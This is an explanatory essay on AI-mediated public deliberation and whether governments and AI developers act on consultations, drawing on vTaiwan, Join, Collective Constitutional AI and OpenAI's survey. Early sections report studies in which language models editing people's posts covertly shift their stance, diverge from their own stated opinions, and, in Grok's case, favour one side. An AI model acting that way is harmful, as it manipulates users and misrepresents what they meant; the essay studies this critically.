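A mediator can include everyone and still change what they said. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models from five families. They gave the models short texts that people had written on 13 contested topics, including gun control, feminism and nuclear energy. They told the models to turn the texts into social media posts or improve existing posts, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning.

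Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 to 1 on how far it was for or against the topic. In the main analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues kept only the new versions that stayed on the writer's side, because people would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicts them. Even in these versions, the stance had shifted. When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts on six topics, for example, it pushed them towards the "in favour" end on every topic except atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns.

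A model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how it will edit posts. Across models and topics, the correlation between stated opinions and edits was only 0.41. The models gave positive opinions of atheism when asked directly, but their edits tended to shift posts against it. A convener who asked a model about its politics before choosing it as a mediator could easily miss this kind of bias.

The shifts in individual posts matter more if people influence one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread through a network:

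$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i\,x_i(0)+(1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f\bigl(x_j(t)\bigr)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion at step $t$, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly that person sticks to their initial opinion, and $W_{ij}$ is how much attention $i$ gives to person $j$. Person $i$ sees $f(x_j)$, the AI-edited version of $j$'s opinion, instead of the actual opinion they would see without AI.

Suppose everyone starts in the middle, at 0.5, and gives 30% weight to their starting opinion. The AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 1, so the first posts move from 0.5 to 0.55. After one step, everyone's opinion is $0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.55=0.535$. They now write slightly more favourable posts, which the AI shifts again. Opinions eventually settle at about 0.595, which is 0.095 above where they started and nearly twice the 0.05 shift the AI made to each of the first posts.

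Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with the AI editing posts for some of them. The long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the shift the AI would cause by editing everyone's starting opinion once. This ratio depends on the data and on the assumptions that users with AI relied on it for every post and that nobody noticed it was changing what they meant. The ratio can also be large because the one-time shift is tiny.

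Such a loop has little time to build up in a one-hour consultation, but it has more in a consultation with many rounds or one that a government repeats every year. Tsirtsis and colleagues also cite evidence that language models can persuade people in conversation and change what people write without their noticing.

### The Habermas Machine's record and the human alternative

Tessler and colleagues, who designed the Habermas Machine, found much less cause for concern in their own tests. On average, the machine's first statements gave minorities weight in proportion to their size, and its revised statements gave them more. The researchers also report no link between bias in the statements and changes in participants' views.

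The machine may have done better than the summarisers because its designers trained it on people's preferences, it chose among many drafts, and dissenters could object to the result. Group size probably mattered too, since one person's opinion is a fifth of the text the model reads in a group of five but only a thousandth in a group of 1,000. The machine's success with small groups is therefore weak evidence about how it would treat minorities in a large one.

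An average can also hide bias on particular questions. Suppose a mediator always gives the "yes" side five percentage points more weight than its share of the group, and the minority is 30% of every group. If the minority says yes on half the questions, it gets a weight of 35% on those and 25% on the rest. Its average weight is exactly 30%, so the mediator looks fair. Anyone using such a test should also publish the results for each question.

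Human mediators can be biased too. The amateur mediators in the 2024 experiments seemed less impartial than the machine, and the moderator of the Uber consultation took part in the debate. Soon after one statement described Uber as part of the IT industry, the moderator added another that placed it in the service industry.

The strongest reason to worry more about a model than about human mediators is that one model may serve every group. Suppose 100 human mediators each push their table's statement in a random direction, typically by five points. Most of these pushes cancel out, so the average across all tables will typically be off by only half a point. If a single model pushes every table's statement two points in the same direction, the average will be off by two points. The human mediators' pushes cancel out only if they lean in different directions, so a convener who recruited all of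 them from one profession or political circle could lose this advantage.

### An option that nobody drafts

A mediator can change the result without distorting anyone's opinion. In the earlier example of the AI assistant that receives a message about hurting someone, suppose nine people are choosing among three rules. Under rule A, the assistant never sends alerts. Under rule B, it sends one only if the user names a victim and a time. Under rule C, it sends one at any mention of violence.

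| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

B beats A by five votes to four and beats C by seven to two, so it wins under the Schulze method. If the language model drafts only A and C, C wins by five to four, although seven of the nine people prefer B to C. That election is fair in the sense that every ballot counts equally and is read correctly, but no counting method can elect an option the model did not draft.

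Other decisions by the mediator can change the winner even when all three rules are available. If the developer counts only first choices, A wins with four. A also wins if the model misreads one of B's three supporters as ranking the rules A, B, C. Five people would then appear to hold that ranking, and A would beat each rival by five to four.

| What the mediator does | Winner |
|---|---|
| Drafts all three and compares them in pairs | B |
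| Drafts all three and counts only first choices | A |
| Drafts all three but misreads one supporter of B | A |
| Drafts only A and C | C |

The Habermas Machine writes 16 drafts, so it has many chances to include a compromise like B, but it isn't guaranteed to. The critique round helps because A's four supporters have a strong reason to suggest B once they see that C is winning. They still have to think of B themselves, and the model has to use their suggestion.

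### Safeguards

Publishing the votes has worked best so far. Gelauff used them to measure how often conveners reject statements, and found that he could not reproduce Polis's groups. But the published data rarely include the timing of events, so readers usually cannot tell when a moderator removed a statement or which statements a participant had seen by then. Moats and Tseng could follow the Uber groups from day to day only with help from someone at Polis. Gelauff recommends that platforms log their settings and what they show participants.

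A convener who uses a model to draft statements would have to publish the losing drafts and the predicted rankings along with the final ballots. Otherwise, when a statement is missing from those ballots, outsiders cannot tell whether the model never wrote it or wrote it and then misjudged its support.

Tessler and colleagues propose letting participants see and correct the model's predictions, which could catch some of these errors. They also suggest that the system could ask someone a clarifying question when it is unsure, or account for its uncertainty when it counts the predicted votes. In the nine-person example, one correction from the misread supporter would restore B. But these are only proposals, and Habermolt's users rarely revised what their agents had submitted, which suggests that many participants would not check the predictions. Correcting a ranking also cannot add an option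 that nobody drafted.

The evidence is mixed on whether using several independent models would help. It could reduce errors that differ from model to model. In the parliamentary study, Cunningham and colleagues found that the Claude models favoured early speakers, while Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favoured late ones. Using several models would do less to reduce errors they share. Every model in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* neglected self-described minorities, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar shifts across model families, possibly because developers train their models on much the same internet text. A convener who saw several models agree might therefore mistake a shared bias for independent confirmation.

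Minority reports could help with these shared biases if the dissenters write them. A report by the model that wrote the main statement might neglect the same people again. The summary studies did not test minority reports, but the finding that the two kinds of minority barely overlap suggests that a convener should both invite anyone who feels unrepresented to contribute and search the original opinions for unusual arguments whose authors may not realise this.

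There is at least one good demonstration of an outside audit. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on the social network X that uses the language model Grok to explain other people's posts. They ran X's published instructions on 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them, five times each, and had another model classify the resulting 1,170 claims. Grok supported the post's position in 35% of its claims about the pro-choice posts but in most of its claims about the pro-life ones.

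They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The bias was no longer statistically significant without the guideline that asked Grok for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". The audit traced the problem to a sentence the platform had written and could delete. Tracing it would have been much harder if the bias had come from the model's training. The audit covered only one topic and 78 posts, and it depended on X having published its instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues say it is unclear whether EU law requires developers to test their models for such shifts, so conveners may have to require access for auditors in their contracts.

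Finally, participants could vote on whether to accept the result. This gives them some protection against a bad draft, but how much depends on the approval threshold and on what happens if they reject it. Suppose the nine people vote on the winning rule, and the assistant will send no alerts unless they approve one. That default is the same as rule A. If approval takes a simple majority, C still passes five to four. If it takes two thirds, C fails, but so would B, because only five of the nine prefer B to no alerts. The four who want no alerts would get their way, and the convener would have decided this by choosing the default.

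A right to reject therefore works better when participants can also add their own alternatives to the ballot, as they can on Polis when the moderator allows it. If the model offers only A and C, any of the nine can then propose B, and a majority can choose it over either.

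## Whether governments and AI developers act on the results

The body that runs the AI system usually decides what to do with the winning proposal, even when participants can reject a draft and add alternatives. Rahwan's loop requires the outcome to change that system. It therefore matters whether the convener had to respond, whether anyone can trace a change to what participants said, and whether the public could object after the convener had decided.

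Taiwan has the longest record on all three, although its consultations mostly concerned laws about technology, not the settings of AI systems.

### From consultation to law

Participedia, an online catalogue of participation projects, lists four stages in the vTaiwan process: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. Peter Cui, a vTaiwan contributor, explains them in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance*. The community first chooses an issue and identifies the stakeholders. It then collects opinions from anyone who wants to take part and looks for points of agreement and disagreement. Stakeholders meet to discuss the most contentious points, and the result goes into draft regulations or a report. vTaiwan's introductory slides show the path from a question to a law, with a note that this is how the process ideally works.

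The consultation on selling alcohol online made considerable progress but did not change the law. Taiwan banned such sales because a website could not check a buyer's age. In March 2016, vTaiwan's *Online conference Part 10 titled “Online Alcohol” is scheduled for March 31st* (2016) invited the public to vote on Polis before a live meeting at the cabinet's offices. The organisers wanted to discuss a trial of online sales and how to keep minors from buying.

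About 450 people took part in a Taiwanese deliberation on online alcohol sales, according to *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (Horton, 2018, MIT Technology Review). They recommended that only a few online platforms should sell alcohol, and that buyers should pay by credit card and collect their orders from convenience stores. Horton reports that the government put these ideas into a draft bill and sent it to parliament within weeks.

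This succeeded in getting a government to respond, but the ban remained. The alcohol act, as published in Taipei City Government's *菸酒管理法* (2017) and last amended in December 2017, still forbids sales by electronic shopping or any other method that cannot identify the buyer's age. A seller who breaks the rule faces a fine of NT$10,000 to NT$50,000.

In August 2022, six years after the consultation, Taipei Times (2022) reported that three organisations were opposing another proposal to lift the ban. They cited the Financial Supervisory Commission's view that a credit card payment does not establish the buyer's age, and a 2013 report in which 80% of the convenience stores investigated had sold alcohol to minors. They were arguing against online sales in general, but their objections apply directly to two of the three safeguards the participants had proposed. People outside the consultation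 did not trust the compromise it had produced, and parliament was entitled to listen to them.

### Counting vTaiwan's successes

Accounts of vTaiwan's success differ in what they count as well as in the totals:

| Account | Cases | People |
|---|---|---|
| ParticipateDB | 24 issues by December 2017 | No total |
| Noveck | 26 pieces of national legislation | Over 200,000 participants |
| Plurality | 28 issues, 80% of which led to legislative action | About 200,000 users at its peak |
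| Participedia | 30 issues | No total |
| People Powered | No figure for policies changed | 200,000 people on its mailing list by 2020 |

ParticipateDB, a directory of participation tools, gives the earliest of these counts, and Participedia includes a 2018 case on the sharing economy. The totals may therefore differ partly because they were counted at different times. The difference between "issues" and "legislation" matters more. Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, credits participants with helping to craft 26 pieces of national legislation. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, which Tang co-wrote, says only that four fifths of 28 cases led to "legislative action". The alcohol bill could count as legislative action even though online sales stayed illegal.

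The figure of 200,000 people is harder to accept as a count of active participants. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes it as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list. The Uber consultation had 1,737 participants in Moats and Tseng's data. If all 28 consultations had attracted that many, and nobody had joined more than one, the total would be just under 49,000. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Join platform & vTaiwan* puts the Uber figure at more than 4,500, but even 28 consultations of that size would total only about 126,000. Perhaps 200,000 people visited the site or signed up for news, but the number who deliberated was probably much smaller.

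vTaiwan's contributors make a more modest claim about influence. They told People Powered that they had no concrete figures on how many policies their work had directly shaped. Instead, they look at whether policymakers mention their discussions, whether agencies invite them to further consultations, and whether their proposals gain support on official platforms. These are reasonable signs that somebody is listening, but they cannot show that a law would have been different without vTaiwan.

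### Why the government stopped using it

Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, told the Daily Beast that the platform had not been used for a major decision since 2018. Noveck quotes him explaining that legislators "don't take it seriously" because the government doesn't have to adopt the platform's recommendations.

Hsu's complaint was about major decisions, so it is compatible with more favorable accounts of vTaiwan from 2020. In January of that year, Tang told an interviewer that vTaiwan kept "generating useful experiments", such as crowdsourced fact-checking and a project to make campaign donations transparent (archive.tw, 2020). In June, Hung (2020) was still recommending the platform as a place where ministers, experts and the public could deliberate. An article from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation says vTaiwan ran into trouble after 2019, when members left, the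 government chose other ways to consult the public and the pandemic disrupted its work. Activities stopped, and volunteers relaunched it in 2023. The article also dates the Uber consultation to 2019, but the original records are from 2015. The error probably comes from confusion with a later dispute over the same company.

The people closest to vTaiwan largely agree about what went wrong. In March 2024, a contributor on g0v (2024), the civic hackers' public chat archive, quoted a draft of *Plurality* that attributed the platform's "relative decline" to the effort it required, its narrow scope and the government's freedom not to respond. He asked whether the community should help revise the passage. The version on *Plurality*'s website replaces "relative decline" with "faced challenges", gives the same three reasons and adds the pandemic.

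Those reasons reinforced one another. Volunteers had to recruit participants, moderate statements and run meetings, which is hard to justify if officials may ignore the outcome. Bertelsmann Stiftung reported in September 2022 that the government could refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan. The process favoured people who were comfortable with technology, so vTaiwan mostly handled digital issues. Tang had hoped that a draft Digital Communication Act would give processes like vTaiwan constant state support.

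Tsai's promise had filled this gap in the early years, but it came from one minister. In a 2025 interview published by archive.tw, Tang says that projects run by a minister without a department often fade when a successor arrives. Tang also suggests that the government was so willing to listen at first because it was unpopular. President Ma's approval rating was 9% in 2014, so a proposal with more public support than that met little resistance. By 2020, approval was around 70%. During the pandemic, the government's command centre set the goals, and civic technologists worked on how to meet them fairly, for instance by improving rural residents' access to masks.

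Tang presents this as advice about when the method works best, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants to use the method to govern AI. A government or company that already has public support has less reason to ask people what they want, even though its systems affect just as many people.

### What passed into Join

vTaiwan's defenders say the government absorbed its methods. The main evidence is Join, an official platform where people can comment on policy and start petitions. If a petition gets 5,000 supporters, the relevant agencies have to discuss it and give a reasoned response. Tang says they take 60 days on average.

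By June 2022, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung, 289 of the 13,853 proposals people had submitted, or about 2%, had reached the threshold. One of them concerned menstrual cups, which Taiwan had restricted for years. A group of businesswomen gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks, and the authorities approved their proposal in March 2017. The petition, the official response and the decision are all on record, so the change is fairly easy to trace. By comparison, Noveck reports that residents of Madrid had submitted 28,000 proposals to the city's online platform since 2015 and only one had become policy.

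Join also reaches far more people than vTaiwan. Tang estimates that about 10 million people, nearly half the population, have been involved in digital participation campaigns "one way or another" over ten years, including some too young to vote. Plurality reports that Join gets 11,000 visitors a day and handles issues outside technology, such as high school start times.

Unlike vTaiwan, Join obliges the government to respond to petitions, though not to agree with them. But it lacks much of vTaiwan's deliberation. People can sign a petition without making any concessions, and Bertelsmann Stiftung found little in-depth interaction on the platform.

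Participation officers were supposed to supply it. These are civil servants in each of the 32 ministries who help colleagues engage with the public. Tang told archive.tw that they deliberated on two cases a month for three years before the pandemic. The officers voted to choose one case from citizens' petitions, and ministers nominated the other. At that rate they would have taken up about 36 petitions, so most of the 289 that reached the threshold must have received a response without this deliberation.

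During the pandemic, the officers moved from deliberating to communicating, and spent much of their time countering false rumours before they could spread. Tang says the network has stayed strong since then, citing the ministries' acceptance of open data and their joint plan for open government. Both are real changes in how officials work, but they are weaker evidence that citizens still take part in the kind of discussion vTaiwan organised.

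vTaiwan itself now depends on Join to get an answer. People Powered describes a group of five to seven active volunteers without direct government support, whose events attract about 50 people. In December 2024 they held one on a new anti-fraud law, because they thought parliament had paid too little attention to human rights when it gave the government more power to prevent crime. The law had already come into force that July. The volunteers then submitted a proposal on Join, which reached the threshold and led to a follow-up meeting planned for October 2025. A petition could therefore reopen a decision after parliament had made it, which is a valuable protection even if the law stays the same.

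The group also presented the results of an event on AI governance to Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission in March 2025. Cui says the commission's recommendations on a draft AI law reflected some of these results, though he does not say which ones.

### The Uber settlement four years later

Under the rules that followed the 2015 consultation, taxis booked through an app could charge more than the meter when demand was high but never less. Uber found this minimum fare the hardest part of the settlement to accept.

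Uber got around this in 2017 by returning to Taiwan with an agreement to work with rental-car firms, whose cars did not have to follow taxi pricing. Two years later, Uber reported in *Service Continues* that it had 10,000 rental-car drivers, more than 200 partner companies and 3 million customers. On 21 February 2019, the transport ministry proposed separating rental cars from taxis again by requiring every rental to last at least an hour.

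Tang discussed the proposal with Uber's managers that April (transcript in SayIt, *2019-04-10 Meeting with Amit Jain*, 2019). Amit Jain of Uber said that 95% of the rental drivers' trips took less than an hour, so the drivers could not continue as they were. Tang replied that they could become app-taxi drivers and that there were enough licences for all of them. One of Jain's colleagues said that would bring the number of taxis close to the legal cap.

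They also disagreed about whether the rule required cars to return to a garage between trips, as the drivers who protested that month feared. Tang said it only barred the cars from picking up passengers on the street, but conceded that the ministry's explanation was ambiguous.

Join had received more than 7,000 comments on the rule, and Jain asked whether the ministry had taken them into account. Tang said it had, and named three lessons. The ministry should clarify the passage about garages, explain how drivers could get taxi licences, and state that cities could override the one-hour minimum. All three lessons were about communicating more clearly, and none would have changed who gained and who lost under the rule.

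Uber complained at the end of the 60-day consultation that the ministry had excluded drivers, rental companies, consumers and platforms from the process. The complaint was odd, because the consultation drew thousands of public comments and Uber met a minister during it. Still, in 2015 Uber and the taxi companies had offered concessions in the same meeting, in front of an audience, whereas in 2019 people could object to a rule but were not bargaining over it. Uber insisted that it had no plans to become a taxi operator, but by the end of the year it had begun moving its drivers into the app-taxi category.

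The 2015 settlement thus remained law, but the parties no longer agreed on it. Tang told Uber's managers that taxi drivers worried about being undercut, not about higher prices. The parties were about as far apart on who should bear the cost of competition as they had been before anyone voted. A consultation on an AI system could leave a similar gap, and the company that runs the system might exploit it much faster than Uber did.

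### California and Japan

Governments with different institutions have followed Taiwan's example. In February 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, launched Engaged California, an online deliberation programme modelled partly on Taiwan. It first asked people affected by the Los Angeles fires how the area should recover, and later asked state employees how to make government work better.

The effects of such a consultation are hard to trace because fire survivors also pressure officials through local councils, insurers and the media. Residents can use the same channels to object to what the state does with their ideas. Newsom's administration made the commitment to listen, much as Tsai did for vTaiwan. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, when his successor can decide whether to keep the programme.

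Politicians and officials in Japan have taken up "broad listening", in which software collects a large number of opinions and language models sort and summarise them. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science fiction writer, used it in his 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo and revised his manifesto in response to what people sent him. He lost, but Tokyo's government later used the technique when it drew up its long-term strategy. In 2025, Anno won a seat in the upper house of parliament. Tang told archive.tw that Anno's new party received more than 2% of the national vote on a platform of broad listening and bridge-building.

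When a candidate publishes each version of a manifesto, people can easily trace the changes, and voters who dislike the final version can vote for somebody else. But the candidate decides which suggestions to accept, and the people who send them do not have to reach agreement with one another. Broad listening is therefore closer to collecting suggestions than to negotiating values.

### Collective Constitutional AI

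An AI developer can act on a consultation more directly than a government can, by training a model on the result. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public control of technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the experiment.

Anthropic was already training its models on a "constitution", a list of principles written by its staff. In this method, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that fits a principle better. These choices train a reward model, which guides the last stage of training. Huang and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if the principles came from the public.

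The researchers recruited about 1,000 US adults through a survey company, matching the population on age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis to vote on rules for an AI chatbot and to suggest their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, repetitive or technically impossible.

Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups, which agreed on most statements. The researchers used group-informed consensus to choose what went into the public constitution. They merged similar ideas and rewrote the statements as instructions for comparing two answers. One principle was to choose the response most accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's existing constitution. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility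 more, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

The selection method excluded some of the hardest questions. The two groups did not agree, for example, on whether the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, or whether it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. A society might need to negotiate this conflict, and Polis correctly showed that the participants had not resolved it. The researchers left both statements out, so the constitution gave the model no agreed way to balance the two concerns.

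Huang and colleagues then trained two versions of a small Claude model, identical except for the constitution. The two performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. Another test checked whether the models relied on stereotypes when a question was ambiguous. The version trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine of the test's social dimensions, which include age, disability and physical appearance. On contentious topics, it was also more likely to reframe a question positively than to refuse to answer. A separate test found little difference in the political views the two models reflected.

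This is unusually good evidence that the process had an effect, because the researchers had a comparison model that differed in only one respect. It is harder to tell which part of the process caused it. The public proposed the ideas, but the researchers chose the threshold for consensus, merged the statements and reworded them. Participants did not vote on the finished constitution or compare the two models before the researchers reported their results.

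The experiment also did not oblige Anthropic to use the public constitution in its products. The company did adopt one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, according to the documentation released with Claude 3 in March 2024. This was a small change to a widely used system, and anyone can trace it to the consultation, but Anthropic alone decided which of the public's principles to adopt.

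In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. Anthropic's staff wrote it after asking for comments from outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and psychology, and from earlier Claude models. Because the text is public, people can compare it with Claude's behaviour and criticise both, including how the text ranks Anthropic's priorities, but they have no vote on changing it.

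### OpenAI's grants and its survey

OpenAI began its own work on public input in May 2023 by offering ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI. The moral graph came out of this programme. When it announced the grants, OpenAI said it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being.

vTaiwan received one of the grants with Chatham House, a British research institute. Its participants voted on Polis and then met to discuss the issues that divided them. According to Friedrich Naumann Foundation, they agreed that developers should take more account of cultural differences, that open-source AI deserved encouragement, and that matters of ethical concern, such as source code and training topics, should be open to public scrutiny. At the meetings, they also concluded that big technology companies should not monopolise the content of AI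 models.

A company that sells access to closed models would have to give something up to meet some of these demands. Participants saw the project as a rare chance to influence OpenAI but doubted that developers would take them seriously. They had good reason for doubt, because OpenAI had paid for experiments in how to ask the public but had made no promise about how it would use the answers. The main result inside the company was a new team called Collective Alignment, announced in January 2024, to work on bringing public input into OpenAI's models.

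That team's survey, which OpenAI published in August 2025 as *Collective alignment*, was more closely connected to a decision. It concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from several countries saw prompts likely to bring values into conflict, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then used a language model to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and looked for differences between the two rankings.

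People mostly preferred the answers that best fit the Model Spec. Where they did not, OpenAI turned the differences into proposed changes, then adopted some and rejected or postponed others. For example, participants were more tolerant of politically tailored content, but OpenAI did not adopt their view because it worried that people could use such content to target voters on a large scale.

OpenAI may have been right about political targeting. A majority in a survey can overlook a danger to people outside it, just as the participants in Taiwan's alcohol consultation may have trusted credit cards too much. But OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the disagreements and ruled on the proposals. The survey participants never discussed the questions with one another, and any who thought OpenAI's reasons were poor could not appeal to anyone else.

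OpenAI published the data and explained which changes it had made and which it had rejected, so outsiders can trace the survey's effect on the Model Spec. Checking whether the models follow the revised text requires the kind of behavioural testing that Rahwan wanted from auditors. Join requires Taiwan's ministries to respond with reasons, and OpenAI's survey comes close to that standard. But 5,000 people in Taiwan can demand a response on a subject they choose, while OpenAI decides when to run a survey and what to ask about.
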